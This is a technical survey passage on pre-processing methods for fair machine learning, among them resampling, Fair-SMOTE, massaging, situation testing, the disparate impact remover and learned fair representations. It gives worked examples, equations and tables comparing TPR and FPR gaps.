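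Kamiran and Calders found that preferential sampling and relabelling were especially effective at reducing discrimination with little loss of accuracy. Like their result for weights, this one concerns selection rates, not TPR or FPR gaps. The Alan Turing Institute's *Preferential Sampling* warns that the method may not help with combinations of characteristics, such as race and sex together.

### SMOTE and Fair-SMOTE

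SMOTE, short for Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, creates new records by interpolation. Nitesh Chawla and colleagues introduced it in 2002 for data in which one label is rare. To make one synthetic record, it takes these steps:

1. Pick a record at random from those with the rare label.
2. Find its nearest neighbours with the same label, usually five.
3. Pick one neighbour at random.
4. Place the new record at a random point on the line between the two.

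In symbols,

new record = original + *u* × (neighbour − original),

where *u* is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose one qualified applicant earns $30,000 and has worked for 2 years, and a neighbour earns $40,000 and has worked for 6. With *u* = 0.25, the synthetic applicant earns $32,500 and has worked for 3 years.

Plain SMOTE balances the labels without regard to group. In the worked example, it would add 200 positive records, about 150 in A and 50 in B. This multiplies the odds of a positive label by 1.5 in both groups, which has the same effect as lowering the common threshold from 0.5 to 0.4. The base rates rise to 0.60 in A and 0.33 in B but remain unequal.

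Fair-SMOTE enlarges every group-label cell to the size of the largest. Here it would add 200 synthetic qualified members of B, so that all four cells have 300 records. If the synthetic records resemble the real ones, the odds triple in B and stay the same in A, as they do with the FairBalance weights. *Bias in Machine Learning Software* (2021), which introduced Fair-SMOTE, reports that the method reduced bias much more than plain SMOTE did.

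### Equal group sizes and equal base rates

Making two groups the same size is a different repair and may leave the gaps unchanged. Suppose an engineer increases B to 600 people by copying 200 of its members at random, about 50 of them qualified and 150 not. B then has about 150 positive and 450 negative records, so its base rate is still 0.25. The odds of being qualified are the same as before at every score, so a flexible model with a group column makes the same predictions and the TPR gap stays at 0.45.

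If the model has no group column, the extra records can move scores in the wrong direction. In the earlier example of a model that sees only score bands, the 200 people in the middle band share a score of 0.475. After the copying, B's members count one and a half times as much as A's, and the shared score falls to 0.46, further below the threshold.

Equalizing group sizes can help when the smaller group has too few records for the model to learn what distinguishes qualified from unqualified people in that group. But Ceccon and colleagues' deletion experiments suggest that a shortage of records is seldom the main cause of a gap. Fair-SMOTE also equalizes group sizes, but it changes the cut-offs because it balances the labels within each group.

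### Fair Up- and Down-Sampling

As with reweighing, balanced training data does not guarantee balanced predictions. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) therefore starts from the desired classifier and works back to the training data that would produce it.

The desired classifier is the most accurate one whose gap stays within a chosen tolerance. They prove that, for a TPR gap, it gives each group its own cut-off on the true scores:

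cut-off in A = 1 / (2 − *t*/*p*_A); cut-off in B = 1 / (2 + *t*/*p*_B).

Here *p*_A is the share of all records that are qualified members of A, and *p*_B is the same for B. The number *t* sets the strength of the repair. At *t* = 0 both cut-offs are 0.5. As *t* rises, A's cut-off goes up, B's goes down and the TPR gap (A minus B) shrinks or stays the same. Accuracy can only fall as *t* moves away from zero, so the best choice is the *t* closest to zero that brings the gap within the tolerance.

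The sampling theorem then says how to build the training data. Keep the mix of features within each cell as it is, and multiply the cell sizes by

positive records: *c* × (1 − cut-off); negative records: *c* × cut-off.

The constant *c* can differ between groups and affects only their sizes. The most accurate ordinary classifier on these data is also the most accurate classifier on the original data that meets the tolerance. As with weights, resampling multiplies a group's odds, here by (1 − cut-off)/cut-off, so the new odds equal 1 at the cut-off.

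In the worked example, *p*_A is 0.3 and *p*_B is 0.1. Setting *t* = 0.052 is enough to meet a TPR tolerance of 0.10. This value puts the cut-offs just below 0.55 and 0.40, so the classifier accepts the middle band of each group.

| Training data | A, positive / negative | B, positive / negative | Base rate, A / B | TPR gap | FPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 300 / 300 | 100 / 300 | 0.50 / 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.283 |
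| Equal group sizes | 300 / 300 | 150 / 450 | 0.50 / 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.283 |
| Uniform sampling | 240 / 360 | 160 / 240 | 0.40 / 0.40 | −0.133 | −0.067 |
| Fair-SMOTE | 300 / 300 | 300 / 300 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.083 |
| Fair Up- and Down-Sampling | 272 / 328 | 135 / 265 | 0.45 / 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.083 |

Fair Up- and Down-Sampling matches Fair-SMOTE's gaps while changing the data much less, and it leaves the base rates unequal. In the example, the TPR gap drops from 0.45 to 0.05 with no values in between because each group has only three scores. The theorem assumes that scores vary continuously. When they don't, the best classifier may have to accept a random share of the people whose scores are exactly at a cut-off.

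Sampling noise can also change the classifier's decisions. The 100 members of A who originally scored 0.55 should appear in the new data as about 50 qualified and 49 unqualified people. A small chance deviation would reverse that balance, and the classifier would reject all 100. If the training program accepts weights, using the same proportions as weights instead of resampling avoids this problem.

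#### The algorithm

Nobody knows the true scores in practice, so the algorithm finds *t* by trial:

1. Train a classifier on the original data and measure the gap. If it is within the tolerance, stop.
2. Choose a value of *t* halfway between the current limits, and calculate the cut-offs and cell sizes from the recorded counts.
3. Resample each cell to its new size and train any classifier on the result.
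4. Measure that classifier's gap on the original records.
5. If the gap is still too large, raise *t*. Otherwise lower it. Repeat until the limits are close together.

These steps apply when the gap is initially positive, and a negative gap requires a negative *t*. The paper's pseudocode reverses step 5, lowering *t* when the gap is too large. This contradicts the paper's proof that the gap shrinks as *t* rises, so an implementation based on the paper needs to correct the step.

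In each round, Zeng and colleagues keep the previous sample and add or remove only as many records as the new cell sizes require, because drawing a new sample each time would make the gap fluctuate between rounds. To save time with neural networks, they adjust *t* during a single training run instead of training from scratch for every value.

#### Extension to equalized odds

Equalized odds needs two numbers, *t*₁ for the TPR and *t*₂ for the FPR. With *q* for the share of all records that are unqualified members of a group,

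cut-off in A = (1 + *t*₂/*q*_A) / (2 + *t*₂/*q*_A − *t*₁/*p*_A);

cut-off in B = (1 − *t*₂/*q*_B) / (2 − *t*₂/*q*_B + *t*₁/*p*_B).

If repairing one gap also brings the other within the tolerance, the second number can stay at zero. Otherwise, the two numbers must put both gaps exactly at the tolerance. In the worked example, the TPR repair leaves an FPR gap of 0.083, so it meets a tolerance of 0.10 for both rates.

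A tighter tolerance is sometimes impossible to meet, because a single cut-off determines both rates in each group. With the three scores in the example, the larger of the two gaps is at least 0.083 unless the classifier accepts everyone, rejects everyone or makes some decisions at random.

#### Experimental results

Zeng and colleagues tested the method with logistic regression on simulated data, using 10,000 training records and 5,000 test records. They controlled the TPR gap and the FPR gap in separate experiments. The table gives averages, with the standard deviation of each gap in brackets.

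| Tolerance | TPR gap reached | Accuracy | FPR gap reached | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.017 (0.013) | 0.730 | 0.020 (0.015) | 0.743 |
| 0.10 | 0.101 (0.022) | 0.744 | 0.099 (0.025) | 0.750 |
| 0.20 | 0.201 (0.024) | 0.752 | 0.199 (0.024) | 0.755 |
| 0.30 | 0.302 (0.025) | 0.756 | 0.297 (0.023) | 0.757 |

Every accuracy is within 0.001 of the theoretical best. But the algorithm's target is the edge of the tolerance, so roughly half of the runs must have ended up slightly outside it. Because the standard deviation is 0.022, someone who needs a TPR gap below 0.10 should aim for about 0.06.

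The experiments on real data test only demographic parity, not the equalized-odds version of the method. With a small neural network and 50 random splits, the average selection-rate gap on Adult came within 0.01 of each tolerance. On COMPAS, a tolerance of zero left a gap of 0.03. The method also lost less accuracy than FAWOS, a variant of SMOTE that adds only positive records from the disadvantaged group.

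The cut-off formulas above assume that the classifier can use group membership when it makes predictions. If it cannot, the best cut-off for each person depends on how likely that person is to belong to each group. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends this theory to several protected characteristics at once, but its algorithms act during or after training and do not resample the data.

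### How many synthetic records to add

Cohen-Inger, Rozenblatt and colleagues (2024) found in *FairUS* that adding synthetic records to COMPAS first lowered the absolute average odds difference and then raised it, probably because the later additions overshot. In the worked example, adding 50 qualified members of B reduces the TPR gap to 0.05. The next 150, which Fair-SMOTE would also add, change no predictions. After 1,050, the classifier accepts everyone in B, and the FPR gap is −0.683.

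FairUS searches for how many synthetic records to add. It generates them with CTGAN, a pair of neural networks in which one produces table rows and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones. For each label, FairUS multiplies the difference in size between the groups by a number from 0 to 2 and generates that many records. It tests 200 pairs of multipliers, trains a random forest with each, and lets the user choose among the resulting trade-offs between accuracy and fairness.

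The next table gives the absolute average odds difference for several datasets. FairGAN also uses CTGAN but, like Fair-SMOTE, adds records until the groups are equal. The FairUS results are for the fairest setting.

| Dataset and characteristic | No repair | Fair-SMOTE | FairGAN | FairUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 0.278 | 0.154 | 0.130 | 0.029 |
| Adult, race | 0.108 | 0.063 | 0.119 | 0.032 |
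| Adult, sex | 0.125 | 0.041 | 0.117 | 0.038 |
| Bank Marketing, age | 0.227 | 0.043 | 0.127 | 0.021 |
| German Credit, sex | 0.065 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.044 |
| Default of Credit Card Clients, sex | 0.017 | 0.042 | 0.033 | 0.007 |

Even on COMPAS, full balancing was better than no repair, though worse than stopping earlier. Across the paper's nine comparisons, Fair-SMOTE narrowed the gaps in five and widened them in four. In those four, the initial gap was at most 0.067, so Fair-SMOTE could narrow it only slightly and could overshoot.

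The figures for FairUS itself are probably too good. Cohen-Inger and colleagues describe no separate validation data for choosing among the 200 trials, and picking the best of so many favours lucky results. Some accuracies are also suspiciously high. On Adult, the random forest scored 0.847 without repair, but up to 0.895 with FairUS and 0.899 with FairGAN. Cohen-Inger and colleagues say they applied FairUS only to the training data, yet one would expect gains this large if synthetic records had also entered the test data. The finding that full balancing can overshoot is more credible, because it also fits Yu and colleagues' results on Default.

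### Copies, invented people and running time

A copied record adds no information, but it can make a model overconfident. Many decision trees, for instance, don't create a branch with fewer than five records, so that no rule depends on one or two people. Five copies of one person's record meet that minimum, so the model can treat that person's quirks as typical of the group. Copies can also make an evaluation misleading if they appear in both the training and test data, so the data has to be split before records are copied.

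Interpolation avoids exact copies but can produce implausible people. For example, averaging a 20-year-old student and a 70-year-old pensioner, neither of whom has a salary, gives a 45-year-old without a salary. Interpolating categories is worse, because if single is coded as 1 and widowed as 3, their average may be the code for married. CTGAN handles categories separately, but it still needs enough real records to learn from. Both methods are therefore least reliable in small cells, where people most want to use them. They also reproduce any label bias, since a synthetic record takes its label from the cell it fills.

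Generating data takes longer than copying it. In Cohen-Inger and colleagues' experiments, Fair-SMOTE took between 24 seconds and 10 minutes per dataset, FairUS between 3 and 25 minutes, and FairGAN between 2 and 65 minutes. On the Adult dataset, with race as the protected attribute, Fair-SMOTE and FairGAN increased the size of the data by 168%, and FairUS by 33%.

### Choosing example rows for tabular foundation models

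Resampling requires no retraining with tabular foundation models, which are large neural networks already trained on many tables. They take a set of labelled rows as context and use them to predict labels for new rows. According to *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji, 2025), current versions don't accept weights for the context rows, so users influence predictions mainly by choosing which rows to include.

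They first gave both groups the same number of rows, which improved fairness only marginally across eight datasets. They suggest that other biases in the data, such as historical or measurement bias, were responsible. Unequal base rates are another possible explanation, because drawing rows at random within each group does not change its base rate. They did not test balancing rows by both group and label, which would have equalized the base rates.

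Choosing rows whose group is hard to predict worked better. The method sets aside 20% of the data to train a model that predicts group membership. For each remaining row, that model returns a set of possible groups designed to contain the true one at least 95% of the time. Only rows whose set contains both groups go into the context, which leaves the foundation model with little information about how group relates to the label.

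On Adult, this reduced the TPR gap of TabPFN, a leading model of this kind, from 0.088 to 0.039 and the selection-rate gap from 0.170 to 0.055. The TPR result is less certain because the initial gap had a standard deviation of 0.051. Accuracy fell from 85.7% to 82.1%, which Kenfack and colleagues attribute mainly to having fewer rows. Accuracy could fall more on data whose features clearly reveal group membership, since few rows would qualify.

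The comparisons also included ways of choosing examples for general language models. One of these, using Llama 2, had a TPR gap of 0.030 on Adult but an accuracy of only 75.7%. The small gap is not impressive, because predicting that nobody earns more than $50,000 would be right about 76% of the time and have no gap at all.

Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, compared models on 120 tasks from US census data and found that the two most accurate, the foundation models TabPFNv2.5 and TabICLv2, were also among the least fair. Their alternative, FairTFM, builds fairness into the original training, and the user only has to mark the group column in the context rows. It improved fairness measures by 32% to 75% relative to the strongest ordinary foundation model, but its accuracy was 2% to 11% lower. This is in-processing by the model's developer,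 but an organisation that supplies only the data can use it as easily as a repaired dataset.

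## Relabelling or removing training records

Unlike reweighing and resampling, which keep every label as recorded, relabelling changes some labels, usually from negative to positive in the disadvantaged group and sometimes from positive to negative in the other group. A few methods delete suspicious records instead. Both relabelling and deletion depend more than other repairs on whether the recorded labels are wrong.

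### Massaging

Kamiran and Calders call their relabelling method massaging. It has four steps:

1. Train a ranking model on the original data and score every record.
2. List the disadvantaged group's negative records from the highest score down. These are the candidates for promotion to a positive label.
3. List the other group's positive records from the lowest score up. These are the candidates for demotion.
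4. Change the labels of the first *M* records on each list, then train the classifier on the result.

In the worked example, each promotion raises B's base rate by 1/400 and each demotion lowers A's by 1/600. The number of pairs needed to equalise the base rates is therefore

*M* = base-rate difference × size of A × size of B / total records = 0.25 × 600 × 400 / 1,000 = 60.

Both base rates become 0.40, and the total number of positive labels stays at 400. Kamiran and Calders show that fewer changes could not equalise the rates while preserving that total.

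Massaging relabels the 60 unqualified members of B with the highest scores and the 60 qualified members of A with the lowest scores. Preferential sampling drops the records of these same 120 people.

| Group | Original score | Labels after massaging, positive / negative | Score after retraining | Prediction at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 200 / 50 | 0.80 | positive |
| A | 0.55 | 40 / 60 | 0.40 | negative |
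| A | 0.18 | 0 / 250 | 0 | negative |
| B | 0.80 | 50 / 0 | 1.00 | positive |
| B | 0.40 | 90 / 10 | 0.90 | positive |
| B | 0.08 | 20 / 230 | 0.08 | negative |

The retrained classifier makes the same decisions as with the Kamiran–Calders weights. Measured against the original labels, its TPR is 0.667 in A and 0.80 in B, so the gaps again change sign. As with preferential sampling, the scores are less reliable than with weights, because B's middle band now ranks above A's top band. A lender that raised its threshold to 0.85 would reject everyone in A.

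Like those weights, massaging overshoots here because it aims at equal base rates. Stopping earlier works better for error rates:

| Pairs of labels changed | TPR gap | FPR gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 19 | 0.45 | 0.283 | 0.79 |
| 20 to 50 | 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.77 |
| 51 to 60 | −0.133 | −0.067 | 0.76 |

With 20 pairs, half of B's middle band has a positive label, which is just enough for acceptance. With 51 pairs, A's middle band falls below the threshold. Anyone who uses massaging to narrow TPR and FPR gaps should therefore tune *M* on separate validation data, with the formula's value as one candidate.

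Massaging can influence models that ignore weights, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers. Kamiran and Calders varied the number of neighbours from 1 to 19 on massaged data and found that accuracy and the remaining difference in selection rates both rose as the number increased. They conclude that models sensitive to label noise suit users who prioritise reducing discrimination, and more stable models suit those who prioritise accuracy.

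The ranking model is a weak point because it learns from the same labels that massaging is supposed to correct. If a manager rejected qualified women who had taken career breaks, the model would learn to give women with career breaks low scores, which would put them near the bottom of the promotion list.

### Comparing similar people

Situation testing is a way of gathering evidence of discrimination for legal purposes. As *From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* (2024) explains, it compares pairs of similar people who differ only in a protected characteristic. In 2011 Luong, Ruggieri and Turini adapted the idea to datasets. For a rejected member of the disadvantaged group, their method finds the *k* most similar people in each group and calculates

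difference = share rejected among neighbours in the same group − share rejected among neighbours in the other group.

If the difference exceeds a set value, the method treats the rejection as discriminatory and changes the label to positive.

Suppose a lender rejected a woman, and *k* is 5. The lender also rejected four of the five women most like her but only one of the five men most like her. The difference in rejection rates is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which exceeds a threshold of 0.3, so her label changes to positive. If the lender had rejected three of the women and two of the men, the difference would be 0.2 and her label would stay negative.

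Such small neighbourhoods produce many false alarms. If the lender rejects half of all applicants like her, whatever their sex, a difference above 0.3 still arises by chance about 17% of the time. With 20 neighbours in each group, this falls to about 2%, but some of those neighbours may not be very similar to her.

The labels in the worked example are correct, so the method should leave them unchanged. Suppose it compares people in B with the people in A whose scores are closest. At a score of 0.80, 20% of labels are negative in both groups. In the middle band, 60% of B's labels are negative against 45% of A's, and in the bottom band, 92% against 82%. No difference exceeds the set value of 0.3, so the method changes no labels and the TPR gap stays at 0.45. With a set value of 0.05, it would relabel 290 of B's 300 unqualified members.

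The result also depends on how the auditor measures similarity. Including a feature that reveals group membership, such as a job done almost entirely by women, can leave a woman with no similar men. Leaving out a relevant feature can make a justified rejection look discriminatory. Lenders and Calders later developed an algorithm that learns each feature's weight from the data.

Discrimination may also have affected the features. If employers pay women less for the same work, a woman who earns $40,000 may be comparable to a man who earns $50,000. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2023), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, therefore use a causal model to estimate what a person's other features would have been if her protected characteristic had been different. They compare her with women like her and with men who resemble this estimated version of her. In two classification scenarios, this uncovered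 more cases of discrimination than ordinary situation testing, though its accuracy depends on the causal model. Their 2025 version extends the method to discrimination on several characteristics at once. Both versions detect discrimination but do not change the labels.

Massaging changes only as many labels as it needs to equalise the groups' base rates, whereas Luong and colleagues' situation testing method keeps relabelling until similar people have consistent labels. Kamiran and Calders think the dataset produced by situation testing is probably more desirable legally, since it contains fewer unexplained differences between individuals, but they doubt whether a classifier trained on it would be free of discrimination.

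### Leaving explained differences in place

Massaging treats the whole difference in base rates as discrimination, even if a legitimate feature explains part of it. *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, 2011) proposes local massaging, which splits the records by such a feature and relabels within each part.

| | Medicine, women | Medicine, men | Computer science, women | Computer science, men |
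|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| Accepted | 15% | 25% | 35% | 45% |
| Target rate | 20% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Labels changed | 40 promoted | 10 demoted | 10 promoted | 40 demoted |

The university accepts 41% of men and 19% of women, a difference of 22 percentage points. If it accepted men and women at the target rate for each programme, it would still accept 36% of men and 24% of women, because more women apply to the more selective programme. Choice of programme therefore explains 12 of the 22 points. Local massaging removes the other 10 by changing 50 labels in each group, while ordinary massaging would change 110 in each to equalise the overall rates.

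The target for each programme is the plain average of its men's and women's acceptance rates. The overall acceptance rates are 17% for medicine and 43% for computer science, but medicine's is low partly because the university discriminates against women and most applicants to medicine are women. If the overall rates were the targets, 15.6 points would look explained, and part of the bias against women would become a bias against medicine.

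In tests on Adult and a Dutch census, Žliobaitė and colleagues confirmed that ordinary massaging can overcorrect. When they treated marital status in Adult as a legitimate explanation for income differences, ordinary massaging left women with an unexplained advantage. Local massaging brought the unexplained difference close to zero for nearly every feature they tried in Adult, but it did less well on the Dutch data, where other features are only weakly related to sex.

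For several explanatory features at once, they grouped similar people by clustering, since few people share the same combination of values.

The choice of explanatory feature can decide the result. The Adult dataset has a relationship column with values such as "husband" and "wife", which explains much of the income difference only because it is nearly a record of sex. Waller and colleagues ask who should choose the feature and point out that the expert may be biased too. Local massaging also aims for equal base rates among people with the same value of the explanatory feature, not for equalized odds.

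### Removing records

Deleting a suspicious record avoids having to decide what its label should have been. Chakraborty, Majumder and colleagues (2020) object in *Fairway* that earlier repairs relied on the recorded labels even though people and algorithms can make biased decisions. Fairway drops the records on which separate models for each group disagree, while FairSituation drops those whose prediction changes when the group value changes. This resembles situation testing, but FairSituation compares two predictions for the same person, whereas Luong and colleagues compare the recorded treatment of different people.

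In the worked example, suppose the only feature besides group is a person's score band (high, middle or low). A model trained on group A accepts the high and middle bands, and one trained on group B accepts only the high band. Their predictions differ for the middle band, so Fairway drops all 200 people in that band. FairSituation drops the same 200 because switching their group changes the prediction.

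The repaired data then contain nobody from the middle band, so the classifier's scores for that band depend on the other two. A logistic regression that has no group column and treats the bands as equal steps gives middle-band applicants a score of 0.44 and rejects them all. The TPR gap is 0.267, the same as a model without a group column produces on the original data, so the removal has not narrowed it. The removal has also widened the difference in base rates from 0.25 to 0.29.

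Both rules select records by prediction, without using the recorded label, so they cannot directly equalise base rates or correct biased labels. This may explain why they barely narrowed the TPR gap on Adult in Yu and colleagues' tests. FairSituation also does nothing if its model has no group column, because switching the group then cannot change a prediction.

AIM uses the labels, and scores each record for bias by comparing it with the records of similar people in the other group. Liu and colleagues remove the small share of records with the highest bias scores, and report less unfairness with little or no loss of predictive performance. Deleting a record has less effect than relabelling it. For example, raising the score of B's middle band from 0.40 to 0.50 takes 10 relabelled negatives or 20 deleted ones.

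### When relabelling corrects errors

*Pre-processing Algorithms* describes relabelling as an attempt to mitigate historical bias. The case for it is strongest when labels record human decisions. Kamiran and Calders give the example of an employment bureau whose labels show whether a company hired each candidate. Companies had systematically favoured white men for senior posts, so a changed label represents the decision an unprejudiced company would have made.

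The case for relabelling is much weaker when labels record outcomes. In another of their examples, a bank uses ethnicity as a stand-in for family support, which helps borrowers who lose their jobs but isn't in the data. The repayment labels may be accurate, and relabelling a borrower who defaulted as one who repaid would teach the classifier something false.

The worked example can show what massaging does in each situation. The next table compares the original classifier with the massaged one under three assumptions about the truth:

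- **Labels correct:** every recorded label is right.
- **Random errors:** a random fifth of B's negative labels and a random fifth of A's positive labels are wrong.
- **Borderline errors:** the wrong labels are exactly the 120 that massaging changes.

| Assumption | Wrong training labels, before / after | True TPR gap, before / after | True FPR gap, before / after | True accuracy, before / after |
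|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels correct | 0 / 120 | 0.45 / −0.13 | 0.28 / −0.07 | 0.79 / 0.76 |
| Random errors | 120 / 192 | 0.59 / 0.08 | 0.37 / 0.02 | 0.69 / 0.71 |
| Borderline errors | 120 / 0 | 0.69 / −0.04 | 0.31 / 0.10 | 0.78 / 0.88 |

If the labels are correct, massaging introduces 120 errors and lowers accuracy. If they contain random errors, it corrects 24 of them but makes 96 correct labels wrong. The decisions still improve in that case, because they depend only on which bands score above the 0.5 threshold. The scores remain unreliable, since B's middle band gets 0.90 while 52% of its members are truly qualified.

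Massaging works best when the wrong labels belong to people near the cut-off, which Žliobaitė and colleagues argue is likely. In their model, a prejudiced decision-maker adds a fixed amount to men's scores and subtracts it from women's, which changes the outcome only for people near the cut-off. Even then, the formula for *M* is based on the assumption that the groups would have had equal base rates without discrimination. If only 20 labels in each group were wrong, changing 60 in each would introduce at least 40 new errors per group.

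### Which labels to test on

The relabelled data should not be used as the test set, because that assumes every label change was right. The classifier in the example has an accuracy of 0.88 and a TPR gap of −0.04 when measured against the massaged labels, the same figures as in the last row of the table. Kamiran and Calders relabelled only the training folds in their cross-validation and tested on unaltered records.

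Testing on unaltered labels is appropriate if the labels are correct. If they are biased, some of a classifier's better decisions are counted as errors. Žliobaitė and colleagues report that their methods lost at most 5% in accuracy, and attribute the loss to testing on historical labels that still contained discrimination. Kamiran and Calders accept that high accuracy on biased labels is a debatable goal, but they use it because any alternative requires assumptions about which labels are wrong and would favour the methods built on those assumptions.

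Independently checked labels for a sample of held-out people avoid both problems. Without them, an organisation cannot consistently call its labels too biased for training and then use them to prove that the repair worked. If it trusts the labels enough to test on them, massaging only moves the groups' cut-offs indirectly, and weighting the records can do that without putting false labels in the data.

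Few experiments show how relabelling affects error rates. Hort and colleagues list 123 publications on pre-processing, of which only 11 cover relabelling, and the main tests of massaging and local massaging measured differences in selection rates. Chakraborty and colleagues evaluated Fairway using the TPR gap and the average odds difference, but Fairway also tunes the training jointly for accuracy and fairness, so the results do not isolate the effect of removing records. An organisation considering massaging should therefore compare it with the Kamiran–Calders weights on its own data, and keep the original labels in a separate column so it can reverse the changes.

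## Transforming features and building similarity-based representations

Unlike reweighing, resampling and relabelling, some methods change each person's features, either to stop a classifier from telling the groups apart or to give people with similar qualifications similar representations. Well-known examples are the disparate impact remover, learned fair representations, optimized pre-processing and iFair. None of them aims to equalize TPRs or FPRs, but they can narrow the gaps under some conditions.

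### The disparate impact remover

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, start from the four-fifths rule. They reason that a classifier cannot favour one group if its features do not reveal group membership. To measure how much the features reveal, they train a second classifier to predict each person's group and average its error rates in the two groups. An average of 0.5 is no better than guessing. They prove that a decision passes the four-fifths rule if no classifier can get this average below 1/2 − *β*/8, where *β* is the share of the disadvantaged group that the decision selects.

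The remover changes one numerical feature at a time:

1. Find each person's rank within their own group.
2. Look up the value at that rank in every group.
3. Replace the person's value with the median of those values, which for two groups is the midpoint.

Feldman and colleagues illustrate this with invented test scores. Women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A man who scores 500 is two standard deviations above the male average. A woman at the same rank among women scores 750, so the repair gives both the midpoint, 625. Men and women then have the same distribution, with an average of 475 and a standard deviation of 75, and everyone keeps their rank within their own group.

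The classifier learns from the repaired features and the original labels. Suppose a new classifier for the worked example sees only the repaired score, and people with equal scores are ranked at random.

| Rank within group | Original score in A | Original score in B | Repaired score | Share qualified, both groups | Prediction at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 12.5% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | positive |
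| Next 25% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.64 | positive |
| Next 4.2% | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.51 | positive |
| Next 16.7% | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.315 | 0.36 | negative |
| Last 41.7% | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.14 | negative |

The classifier now accepts 41.7% of each group, so it satisfies demographic parity exactly. But its TPR is 0.667 in A and 0.813 in B, and its FPR is 0.167 in A and 0.284 in B. The TPR gap has changed from 0.45 to −0.147 and the FPR gap from 0.283 to −0.118, much as they did with the Kamiran–Calders weights.

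The classifier must not use the group column as an input. If it did, it could learn that a repaired score of 0.60 means an 80% chance of being qualified in group A and a 40% chance in group B. It would then reproduce the original decisions and their gaps.

A partial repair moves each value only part of the way:

new value = (1 − *λ*) × original value + *λ* × fully repaired value.

With *λ* = 0.5, the man's 500 becomes 562.5 and the woman's 750 becomes 687.5. Feldman and colleagues use *λ* to trade accuracy against equal selection rates. Someone who cares about error rates should instead choose *λ* by measuring the TPR and FPR gaps on validation data, because a full repair can overshoot.

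The method also needs features with a natural order, so Feldman and colleagues dropped unordered categories from their data. Because it repairs each feature separately, combinations of features can still hint at a person's group. If high-earning men tend to have large debts and high-earning women small ones, a high income with a small debt still suggests a woman after both features have been repaired.

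The loss of useful information varies widely. Feldman and colleagues measured the average of the TPR and the true-negative rate (1 minus the FPR). On Adult, a full repair by sex lowered it only from about 74% to 72%. On German Credit, a full repair by age lowered it from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than random guessing.

### Learned fair representations

Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, replace each person's features with degrees of resemblance to a small set of invented people, called prototypes. A person at distance *d*ₖ from prototype *k* gets the membership

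*M*ₖ = e^(−*d*ₖ) / (sum of e^(−*d*ⱼ) over all prototypes *j*).

If a person is at distances 1 and 2 from two prototypes, their memberships are 0.73 and 0.27. Each prototype also has a score between 0 and 1, and a person's predicted score is the average of the prototype scores, weighted by membership. If the prototypes score 0.9 and 0.2, this person's score is 0.71.

Training chooses the prototypes and their scores to minimise a weighted sum of three losses:

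- **Parity loss:** the difference between the two groups' average membership in each prototype, added up over all prototypes.
- **Reconstruction loss:** the squared difference between each person's features and the features that their memberships imply.
- **Prediction loss:** the usual penalty for scores far from the recorded labels.

The first term hides the group, the second preserves other information, and the third keeps the representation useful for the task. Zemel and colleagues imagine an impartial body building the representation and passing it to companies, which could train any classifiers they liked. In one test, they built a representation for predicting income on the Adult dataset and used it to predict age instead. Accuracy fell by less than 7%, while the difference between men's and women's average predictions fell by more than 97%.

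If both groups have the same average memberships, they also have the same average score. Equal average scores don't guarantee demographic parity once a threshold is applied. Suppose every member of A belongs half to each of the two prototypes above, while half the members of B belong almost entirely to the first prototype and the other half almost entirely to the second. The average score is 0.55 in both groups, but at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier accepts all of A and only half of B.

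### Optimized pre-processing

Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, change both features and labels, and do so at random. For every combination of group, features and label, their method calculates the probability of turning that record into each other possible record. It looks for the probabilities that

- keep the overall distribution of features and labels as close as possible to the original;
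- keep the ratio of any two groups' shares of each label within *ε* of 1;
- keep the expected penalty for changing any kind of record at or below a limit, *c*.

The third condition protects individuals. Without it, the method could replace each person's record with that of someone drawn at random from the whole population. This would equalise the groups and preserve the overall distribution, but each person's new record would be unrelated to their original one.

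The practitioner sets the penalties. For COMPAS, Calmon and colleagues set a penalty of 1 for moving someone to the next age band or the next band of prior offences, and 2 for changing the severity of the charge or changing a label from "reoffended" to "did not reoffend". They set a penalty of 10,000 for larger jumps in age or prior offences and for changing a label from "did not reoffend" to "reoffended", which nearly ruled out these changes. With *ε* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.5, the share recorded as reoffending changed as follows.

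| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | 59.3% | 40.4% |
| White men | 43.0% | 40.4% |
| Black women | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| White women | 36.7% | 36.7% |

These results do not fit the stated limit. Reaching 40.4% requires changing the labels of about a third of the black men recorded as reoffending, but a penalty of 2 and a limit of 0.5 allow at most a quarter to be changed. Calmon and colleagues probably used looser settings than the ones they describe.

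The method alters labels, so the objections to relabelling apply to it too. It also becomes impractical with many features. Celis, Keswani and Vishnoi (2020), in *Data preprocessing to mitigate bias*, point out that the optimisation has a variable for every possible record, so its running time grows exponentially with the number of features. Twenty yes-or-no features allow about a million possible records. Their alternative needs far fewer variables but also aims at equal shares of positive labels.

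### iFair

*iFair* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2018) leaves out group fairness. Its motivating example is a search for brand strategists on the German job site Xing. The first ten results met a test of gender balance, but a man with a work-experience score of 139 and an education score of 25 ranked fifth, while a woman with scores of 123 and 56 ranked thirtieth.

iFair also describes people by their membership in prototypes, but it minimises only two losses:

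loss = *λ* × reconstruction loss + *μ* × sum over all pairs of people of (distance between their new records − distance between their original unprotected features)².

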